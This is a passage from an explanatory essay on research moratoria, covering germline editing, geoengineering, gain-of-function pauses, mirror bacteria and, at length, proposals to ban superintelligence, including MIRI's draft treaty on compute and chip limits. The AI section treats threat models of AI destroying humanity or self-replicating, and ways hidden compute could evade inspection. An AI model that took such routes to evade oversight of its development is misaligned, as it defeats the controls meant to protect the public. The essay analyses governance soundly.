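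The European convention was already stricter. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they are not meant to alter the genome of descendants. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* notes that the limit on purposes also applies to research. The Council re-examined the article in 2022 and kept the ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Britain and Germany are outside the convention but forbid germline editing under their own laws.

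### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent infection at conception, so the editing put the children at risk for little benefit. One twin had only one of her two copies of the gene altered, and neither girl had the natural mutation known to protect people. A third edited child was born in 2019.

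A journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, not an inspector, discovered the experiment by finding documents about it in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui then released videos he had prepared. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not reported them to any authority, though some had advised him against going ahead.

Chinese guidelines of 2003 prohibited putting edited embryos into a womb but set no criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. It found that he and two colleagues, who received lighter sentences, had forged ethics documents. He left prison in 2022. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has punished implanting edited or cloned human embryos with up to seven years in prison.

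He Jiankui's case shows that professional disapproval could not stop a determined scientist who expected fame, but his punishment may have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to implant edited embryos, then said he would wait for official approval. Nobody has reported a birth from his work.

### New moratorium proposals and new companies

In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two inventors of CRISPR methods, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making genetically modified children. *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, the Genetic Literacy Project's summary of a commentary on the appeal, compares the proposed moratorium with the suspension of some gene therapy trials after a patient died in 1999. Gene therapy recovered after years of closer supervision.

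The 2019 plan asked governments, rather than scientists, to pledge not to permit heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Afterwards a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, allowed about two years for international discussion, and judged that its people broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout as long as nobody implanted the embryos. Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR, did not sign and said she preferred strict regulation. Governments did not adopt the plan.

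Many countries already had their own bans. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Far fewer had rules on editing embryos or reproductive cells for laboratory research, which 23 countries prohibited and 11 expressly permitted. Governments that agree on banning the birth of edited children are therefore still divided over the research, as they were over cloning.

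The United States has no criminal law against heritable editing. Since late 2015, Congress has used the annual budget to forbid the FDA to consider applications for trials of it. Because a trial without the FDA's permission is illegal, this works as a ban, but Congress has to renew it each year.

In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members sell or develop treatments for living patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage that business. Several American start-ups were by then pursuing heritable editing. Manhattan Genomics, whose co-founder Cathy Tie had been married to He Jiankui, said it wanted to correct disease genes in embryos. Preventive said it had raised almost $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, and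 that it would not attempt a pregnancy until safety was established. According to press reports in November 2025, Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

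## Climate experiments, pathogens and mirror bacteria from 2008

Since 2008, governments and scientists have tried to restrict research on changing the climate, making viruses more dangerous, and building mirror-image bacteria. In all three fields, an experiment that went wrong could harm people far away who had no say in it.

### Iron in the ocean

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate to counteract global warming. Some methods slowly remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others reflect sunlight, and some of these could cool the Earth within about a year at very low cost, so a single country might act alone. By 2016 Herzog and Parson had found eighteen proposals for a moratorium, most of which did not specify what the pause would achieve.

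The earliest international restrictions concerned ocean fertilisation, in which a ship spreads iron or another nutrient to make plankton grow. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when they die. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. Governments responded through the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, two treaties against dumping waste at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, hosts both.

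In October 2008 the members of the two treaties adopted a non-binding resolution that governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for "legitimate scientific research". Two years later they adopted a procedure for deciding which projects qualify. Under IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)*, governments should judge each proposal separately and "with utmost caution".

A German and Indian expedition had already tested the exemption in January 2009. The German research ministry suspended the experiment while the ship was at sea, had the plans reviewed, and let the scientists continue about two weeks later. The iron they added produced a bloom of plankton, but small animals ate much of the plankton and little carbon sank. This result weakened the commercial case for ocean fertilisation, and a complete ban would have prevented the experiment.

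### The biodiversity decision of 2010

In October 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a treaty on protecting living species, extended the restrictions to all geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. According to CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the decision "invites" governments to consider guidance, according to their own circumstances and priorities, to make sure that no such activities take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for them and governments have properly considered the risks. *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering*, a report in the American chemistry magazine C&EN, called the result a ban by more than 190 nations, which is stronger than the decision's text.

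The decision exempts small studies that take place in a "controlled setting", respect the treaty's rule against harming other countries' environments, are necessary to collect specific data, and are thoroughly assessed beforehand. ETC Group (2010), a campaign group that opposes geoengineering, accepted that this would allow much of the research then under way, such as computer modelling. The decision also covers only activities that may affect biodiversity, so very small experiments generally fall outside it, according to Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2019). A scientist who released a kilogram of chalk dust from a balloon, for example, might not need the exemption.

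The moratorium is supposed to last until the science is better, but it restricts the outdoor experiments that could supply some of that science. Small studies can show how particles behave in the air or how plankton respond to iron, but not how the whole climate would react. Bart Gordon, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, warned at the time that a research moratorium "stifles science" when people most need to understand the risks. Supporters of a strict rule argued, reasonably, that successful small tests would create pressure for larger ones.

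Few governments appear to have done much about the decision. In a later text, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the treaty's members noted that "very few Parties" had reported any measures to carry it out. The members reaffirmed the moratorium in 2012 and 2024, and in 2024 they also urged one another to implement it, according to ETC Group (2024). The United States has never joined the treaty.

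### The experiment off Canada

In July 2012 a company owned by the village of Old Massett, in the islands of Haida Gwaii off western Canada, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific from a fishing boat. The villagers had put about 2.5 million Canadian dollars into the project. They hoped the resulting plankton would feed young salmon and that they could sell carbon credits. Their partner was Russ George, the former head of Planktos.

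The public learned of the iron release three months later from campaigners and a British newspaper. The company said Canadian officials had known of its plans, and the government said it had given no permission. Investigators searched the company's offices in 2013, but nobody is known to have been charged. Satellites recorded a large plankton bloom, and fishermen caught a lot of salmon the following year. Because the project had no proper comparison area, scientists could not tell whether the iron was responsible.

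The villagers had described their project as salmon restoration, and it needed only an ordinary boat and a common chemical. Herzog and Parson write that private money, unclear rules and concealed intentions allowed a few small geoengineering experiments to go ahead. In their view, these experiments mostly provoked opposition and taught scientists little. They also found that public funders, under pressure from both sides, had avoided large research programmes. The political dispute may therefore have held back open research more than it held back people willing to act without permission.

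### The amendment of 2013

In October 2013 the members of the London Protocol agreed to make their rule on ocean fertilisation legally binding. Under IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)*, governments "shall not allow" anyone to place material in the sea for a listed geoengineering activity unless the list says the activity may receive a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and it can receive a permit only if it is legitimate scientific research.

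An applicant has to explain why no other method could answer the research question, submit the plan to other scientists for review, have enough money to finish the work, and promise to publish the results. The government must consult affected countries and should seek their consent. If it lacks the information to judge the likely effects, it must refuse. The applicant's financial interests may not influence the experiment, and nobody should profit directly from it, although researchers may earn money from patents later. The Haida Gwaii project would have had trouble meeting several of these conditions, particularly the ban on direct profit.

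Under the treaty text, the amendment's new prohibition covers only the methods on its list. Other methods, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater, stay outside it until members vote to list them. IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a guide on the agency's website, instead describes the amendment as prohibiting every method except those on the list.

The amendment is also not yet in force. Under the general rule in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, two-thirds of the members must accept an amendment, which then binds only those that have accepted it. The Protocol has about 55 members, so about 37 must accept. Britain was the first, according to Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016), and by 2025 only nine had done so. At that rate, about one country a year, the amendment would take effect in the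 2050s.

Until then, governments rely on the earlier resolutions, whose status is disputed. A draft in the London Convention/London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024) uses square brackets to leave open whether those resolutions "apply" to all members of the older convention or only "remain relevant" to them.

Companies have become more interested in using the sea to remove carbon dioxide. In the IMO's 2025 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, members noted that commercial activities could cause harm and made a plan to get more countries to ratify. They also agreed to discuss what the rule against profit means. A strict reading would keep out any company that sells carbon credits from its trials, while a loose one could let a business present its ordinary operations as research.

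In October 2026 the members adopted procedures for assessing research on ocean fertilisation, on adding alkaline substances to seawater and on sinking plant matter, as PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports. They said more research was required before any activity could go beyond the research stage. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) adds that the procedures are not a general authorisation for commercial projects. After 18 years, the members still had no binding ban in force.

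### Balloons, states and sunlight

No treaty deals specifically with reflecting sunlight, but local opposition has stopped several experiments. Harvard scientists wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon to see how the particles behaved. In 2021 they called off a test flight in northern Sweden that would have released no dust, after Sámi representatives and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a university team from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, even though the city's consultants had found no significant health risk.

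Private actors have been harder to stop. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced it would prohibit such experiments. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them.

Some American states then passed bans. Tennessee's law of 2024 forbids releasing chemicals into the air with the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and it requires public airports to report aircraft carrying equipment for such work. These laws allow scientists to model geoengineering on a computer but prohibit even tiny outdoor tests. A power station may lawfully emit far more sulphur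 because its emissions are not meant to change the climate.

Many supporters of the state bans believe that aircraft already spray the public in secret, though there is no evidence of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues against state and federal bans and calls for researchers to report openly on the technology's benefits and drawbacks. The federation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) praises Alaska for moving from a ban towards permits and close supervision.

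In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international agreement under which governments would not use solar geoengineering, fund its development or allow outdoor experiments. They argued that no fair system could decide on the world's temperature, so research would only bring an ungovernable technology closer. Opponents replied that a government facing a climate emergency might use the technology anyway, and would know less about the consequences if research had been banned. Switzerland proposed at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 that experts study the subject, but withdrew the proposal both times because governments could not agree. In 2025 a British government research agency announced about £57 million for geoengineering research that included small outdoor trials.

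### The pause in pathogen funding

In biology, "gain of function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new ability, and much of this work is harmless. The political dispute is about the small part of it that might make a germ deadlier or more contagious in people. Supporters say this research can help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics doubt that it has produced much of practical use and fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

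The dispute became public in late 2011, when two teams with American funding reported that they had made a strain of bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause to a year. A US advisory board first asked journals to leave out important details, then accepted revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full.

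In 2014 several accidents at American government laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of staff to anthrax, revived the argument. On 17 October the White House announced that it would not fund new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House also asked scientists already doing such work, with public or private money, to pause voluntarily. The pause did not cover tests on natural strains unless the tests were likely to make the strains more dangerous.

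NIH, the main funder, halted 21 projects by its own later count, though reports in 2014 gave the number as 18. It then let 10 of the 21 resume, including attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments on the animals. The pause was defined so broadly that it covered work useful against disease, but NIH corrected this by granting exemptions while keeping the pause in place.

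The underlying disagreement was about how likely a laboratory accident was to start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working on highly contagious and deadly flu strains had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting one. At the higher figure, ten such laboratories would have about a 10% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years, because 1 − 0.999^100 is about 0.095. At the lower figure, the chance would be about 1%. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two bird flu teams, replied that the estimate ignored the special precautions in laboratories like his, and that the true risk was many orders of magnitude smaller. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to settle the question from past records.

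### The review system and its gaps

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. By then the government had commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, and its advisers had concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra control. The replacement system required funding agencies to refer a proposal to a health department panel if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced germ that could cause a pandemic. The panel weighed the likely benefits against the risks and looked for safer ways to answer the same research question. The system did not apply to monitoring natural outbreaks or developing vaccines.

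The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. The department did not publish the members' names or their reasoning, and the public learned from a magazine in 2019 that the panel had approved two flu projects. The small number could mean that such research was rare or that agencies referred too few projects. In 2023 the US government's audit office complained that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated".

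A review that depends on an experiment's expected result can miss one with a surprising result. NIH had decided that a grant for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where Covid-19 first appeared, did not need the panel's review. In 2021 it told Congress that one experiment had unexpectedly made mice sicker, and that EcoHealth Alliance, the American organisation running the grant, had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the charge. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have become it. The problem with the review exists whether or not a laboratory had anything to do with the pandemic.

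Florida went further than the federal government in May 2023 by banning research reasonably likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, whoever funded it. The federal government issued a broader funding policy in May 2024, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, one day before the new policy was due to start, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that required officials to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that American officials judged to have inadequate oversight. It suspended federal funding for such research everywhere else, including the United States, until the replacement policy was ready. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal grants for biological research for up to five years.

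The definition covers any infectious agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus. It applies to work that could have significant consequences for society and that is meant to produce, or does produce, one of seven results, such as making a germ more harmful or helping it resist treatment. Including unintended results addresses the gap in the earlier system, but scientists cannot always know beforehand whether a project will be legal to fund.

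NIH gave universities until 30 June to search their grants for possible violations. In July it moved to suspend more than 40 projects, including some on tuberculosis, a disease that kills over a million people a year and often resists drugs. Some researchers protested that their work had no realistic chance of starting a pandemic. Others welcomed the order because scientists had been slow to control dangerous experiments themselves.

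The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement policy, and they missed that deadline in September 2025. The suspension lasts until the policy is ready, so the delay extended it. The American pause on embryo research had continued after 1980 for a similar reason.

The order could not itself forbid privately funded research. It directed officials to draw up a plan for overseeing such work and to propose legislation if they needed it. Privately funded companies could therefore continue, subject to ordinary safety laws and any state ban, as could laboratories abroad that did not depend on American grants. This gap is limited because NIH funds so much virology.

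### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Proteins in ordinary life use almost entirely left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but chemists can already make many mirror molecules, some of which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

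In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, and published a technical report of about 300 pages at the same time. The group included two Nobel laureates and several biologists who had been interested in building such cells themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the danger.

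Their main concern was that people, animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or to fight it properly, because immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough food it could use, it might spread through the environment with no way to remove it. The scientists estimated that building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money.

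"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (Science, 2024) argued that mirror organisms should not be created unless strong new evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It recommended that authorities forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. The 1975 Asilomar meeting had relied on weakened bacteria to let genetic engineering resume, but the paper did not accept weakened strains as a solution because such safeguards could fail or someone could deliberately remove them.

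The scientists wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, including work on drugs. Researchers could also study how immune cells react to mirror molecules without making anything alive. They could therefore gather evidence that might justify lifting the request without doing the forbidden experiment.

Critics objected that mirror bacteria were too distant a prospect to justify restrictions, and that the alarm could frighten funders away from useful chemistry. Some doubted the danger itself, since a mirror bacterium would be poorly adapted to food whose molecules have the opposite form. The scientists' report had considered this and concluded that some mirror bacteria could probably find enough to live on. Nobody can settle the question completely without a mirror bacterium to test. The argument for restraint is that the world would lose fairly little by never having mirror bacteria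 but might be unable to undo their release.

### Responses to the warning

The scientists set up a fund to organise further discussion, and researchers, ethicists and officials met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025. The Institut Pasteur, a French centre for research on infectious disease, hosted the Paris meeting. Some funders said they would not support attempts to make mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which had struggled with human cloning, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General also drew attention to the risk. These UN bodies can only advise governments. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one for peaceful research.

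Most participants in these discussions agreed that nobody should build a complete mirror organism, but they disagreed about how early to stop. The debate in Manchester focused on a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Banning only the finished cell would leave very little time to act, but banning the ribosome too would stop medically useful work. People who want to prohibit superintelligence before it exists also have to choose a stopping point.

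The request has had favourable conditions so far, because no company depends on selling mirror bacteria, no army is known to want them, and the people best able to build them were among the first to object. Nobody is known to have defied the request, but nobody is yet able to build mirror bacteria. The real test will come if a small laboratory that disagrees with the request can afford to do the work.

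## Proposals to ban advanced AI development from 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest model on public sale, eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

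The signatories wanted companies to stop building larger models while experts wrote shared safety rules. If the companies refused, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted AI research to continue but to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. The letter cited human cloning, heritable gene editing and gain-of-function research as evidence that society could hold back a technology.

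Nobody could have applied the letter's test, "more powerful than GPT-4", because the letter did not define it, OpenAI had not published how much computation it had used to train GPT-4, and developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 included the inventors of the method they wanted to suspend, whereas most of the 2023 signatories had no control over the leading laboratories. None of those laboratories paused, and Musk, a signatory, was already setting up his own AI company.

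A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too short. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with methods like today's. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both ideas later appeared in MIRI's draft treaty.

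### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it that autumn, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

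The statement called for a ban of unlimited length instead of a six-month pause, but only on superintelligence, which nobody had built. Companies could go on training larger models. Since nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, a company could have endorsed the statement without changing its plans.

### A treaty run by two countries

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a detailed version of such a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers intend the treaty to hold back superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly for decades.

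The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council. The Council could admit other countries later, but it would act only by consensus, so either founder could block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would handle daily work. Its director could change a technical limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Amendments would need only the Council's agreement, so the two governments could rewrite the treaty for every other member.

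Scher and colleagues give the United States and China this much power because the two countries lead the field. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years, so the ban has to be worldwide. The treaty would let members buy AI chips and use them under supervision, but would normally deny them to everyone else.

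### Limits on training and chips

The draft sets its limits in FLOP of training computation.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
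| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train many existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. People could continue to use those models but could not retrain them extensively. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

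The limit on chips is measured in H100s, a type of NVIDIA processor. Any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few individuals.

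The number 16 follows from the training limits. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An unmonitored group using them could therefore reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

A government could hide a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the forbidden level in 12 days, and 100 would reach it in four months. Agencies could therefore miss clusters large enough to break the treaty. With the methods of 2025, a single run at the forbidden level would be very unlikely to produce superintelligence, so missing such a cluster becomes dangerous mainly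 if methods improve.

### Why the draft forbids research

A fixed compute threshold weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years (3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3).

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
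|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 1 week |

After 4.2 years, anyone could lawfully train a model as capable as those forbidden today without telling an inspector. The practical protection would weaken much sooner, because by the second year someone could train such a model on an unmonitored cluster in a few months.

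If the Technical Body kept lowering the limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but accept one here because a limit on computation alone would not last.

The 4.2 years is an illustration rather than a forecast. The threefold rate comes from a period when companies could test ideas in very large experiments, and progress might slow if a treaty stopped those. Progress could also jump because of a single invention. According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

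Article VIII restricts four main kinds of research:

1. better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs;
2. ways to train AI across scattered computers or to evade the limits;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The Technical Body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

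That condition would be hard to apply. For example, researchers developed one common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. An official enforcing Article VIII would have had to classify the method as either safety research or a forbidden improvement, even though it was both. The ban on publishing and teaching would also invite a free-speech challenge in American courts.

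### Checks on researchers

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes forbidden work, and receives reports from anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country. The Technical Body could also monitor the jobs of people who had worked on restricted subjects and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

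Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible because advanced AI development depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The American officials who reviewed encryption papers around 1980 had only a few dozen researchers to follow.

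Another weakness of the interviews is that a researcher's own government may supervise them to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. A scientist in a secret state project is unlikely to confess in front of an official from that state. Article X offers whistleblowers asylum and confidential channels, which would probably help more. The MIRI researchers admit that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

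A member that suspects a violation could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The Executive Council would first have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on its own territory. They would then have to rely on spying, which the treaty allows for by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance.

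### The precedents the draft claims

The commentary on Article I cites the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) as a precedent for "preventing the development of dangerous new technology". The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but members may still design, test, build and store them. Scher and colleagues concede that the wording would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon, which undermines their comparison.

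*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a Red Cross lawyer's account of the negotiations, reports that ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that a production ban would need intrusive checks, and the conference left it out. The states in favour could only record their wish to return to the subject later.

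The protocol is still a useful precedent for acting early. According to Doswald-Beck, it was the first time since 1868 that governments had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it in battle. In 1995 a Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser able to blind people a kilometre away. The United States dropped its opposition three weeks before the conference and cancelled the rifle laser that October. But it gave up little, since armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide weapons. Under the MIRI draft, companies and governments would have to give up the general-purpose progress they most want.

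The draft has much stronger precedents for its rules on equipment. The limits in the 1922 naval treaty forced its members to scrap existing warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, lorries leaving a former missile factory. Counting AI chips and watching the factories that make them would reasonably extend this practice, especially since one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

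The precedents for controlling research are weaker. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule on nuclear information, which restricts disclosure rather than research, and the American recruitment of German rocket engineers after 1945, which continued dangerous research in another country. They also write that U.S. export rules held back private encryption until 1996, but those rules did not restrict its use within the United States.

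The draft also differs from the institutions it cites as models. Its Executive Council is based on the board that supervises nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes. Its challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but MIRI's council must approve an inspection before it begins, while the Convention's council can only vote to stop one.

### Outcomes and measurable inputs

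Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the law enforceable, but it also treats some harmless projects as grave threats. An unauthorised weather model that exceeded 10^24 FLOP, for example, would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

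Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers defining the ban by what a system can do. Governments might prohibit AI that can copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks of a certain difficulty, or do a large share of today's mental work. Such a rule would target the danger more directly and would not need adjusting every time algorithms improved. But nobody has defined these abilities in a way that would prevent a determined developer from evading the ban, and governments might disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid.

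Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what AI models can do, but they propose limiting computation instead because inspectors can assess it before training begins. A model's abilities can also change after training, for example when users discover a better way to instruct it.

The laser negotiators had a similar argument about how to define blindness. Some delegations proposed a numerical limit based on the standard eye chart so that they could establish a violation. A leading eye specialist told them that the chart mainly measures blurred vision, while lasers destroy parts of the retina. The negotiators kept the number and added a description of serious, permanent loss of sight. The MIRI draft also combines two measures, limiting computation before training and then letting the Technical Body test the finished models and adjust the limits.

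### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which uncontrolled AI progress ends in disaster. On 9 July 2026 it released a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the scenario's premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

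The plan would ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, lists this ban among the plan's main principles. The two governments would regulate AI jointly, with licensed data centres and auditors, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of the scenario's contributors. In *Executive summary*, a reader's summary of the plan, the countries declare their computing power, pause training, and then resume it with their algorithms made public. In the scenario, the halt to large-scale AI research lasts about six months in 2029.

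MIRI wants to stop people from developing better algorithms, whereas Plan A would publish them. If every laboratory could read its rivals' research, none would gain much from a secret discovery, and outside scientists could check whether a new system was safe. But a hidden project could also read everything, which would save it years of work.

The plan tries to manage this risk by slowing algorithmic progress and getting most improvement from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. Algorithmic progress would have to slow a great deal. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, ten years of published research would reduce it about 59,000-fold (3^10 = 59,049). A cluster too small to notice could then do what only the largest data centres can do now.

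Semafor reports that accelerationist critics of the plan, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the claim that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the plan's openness but objects that it explains in detail how governments would see what every computer is doing without giving them a procedure for making decisions. The United States and China could have identical information about a new model and still disagree about whether to allow it. MIRI would resolve such a dispute with a veto, which favours the cautious side.

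### When the ban would end

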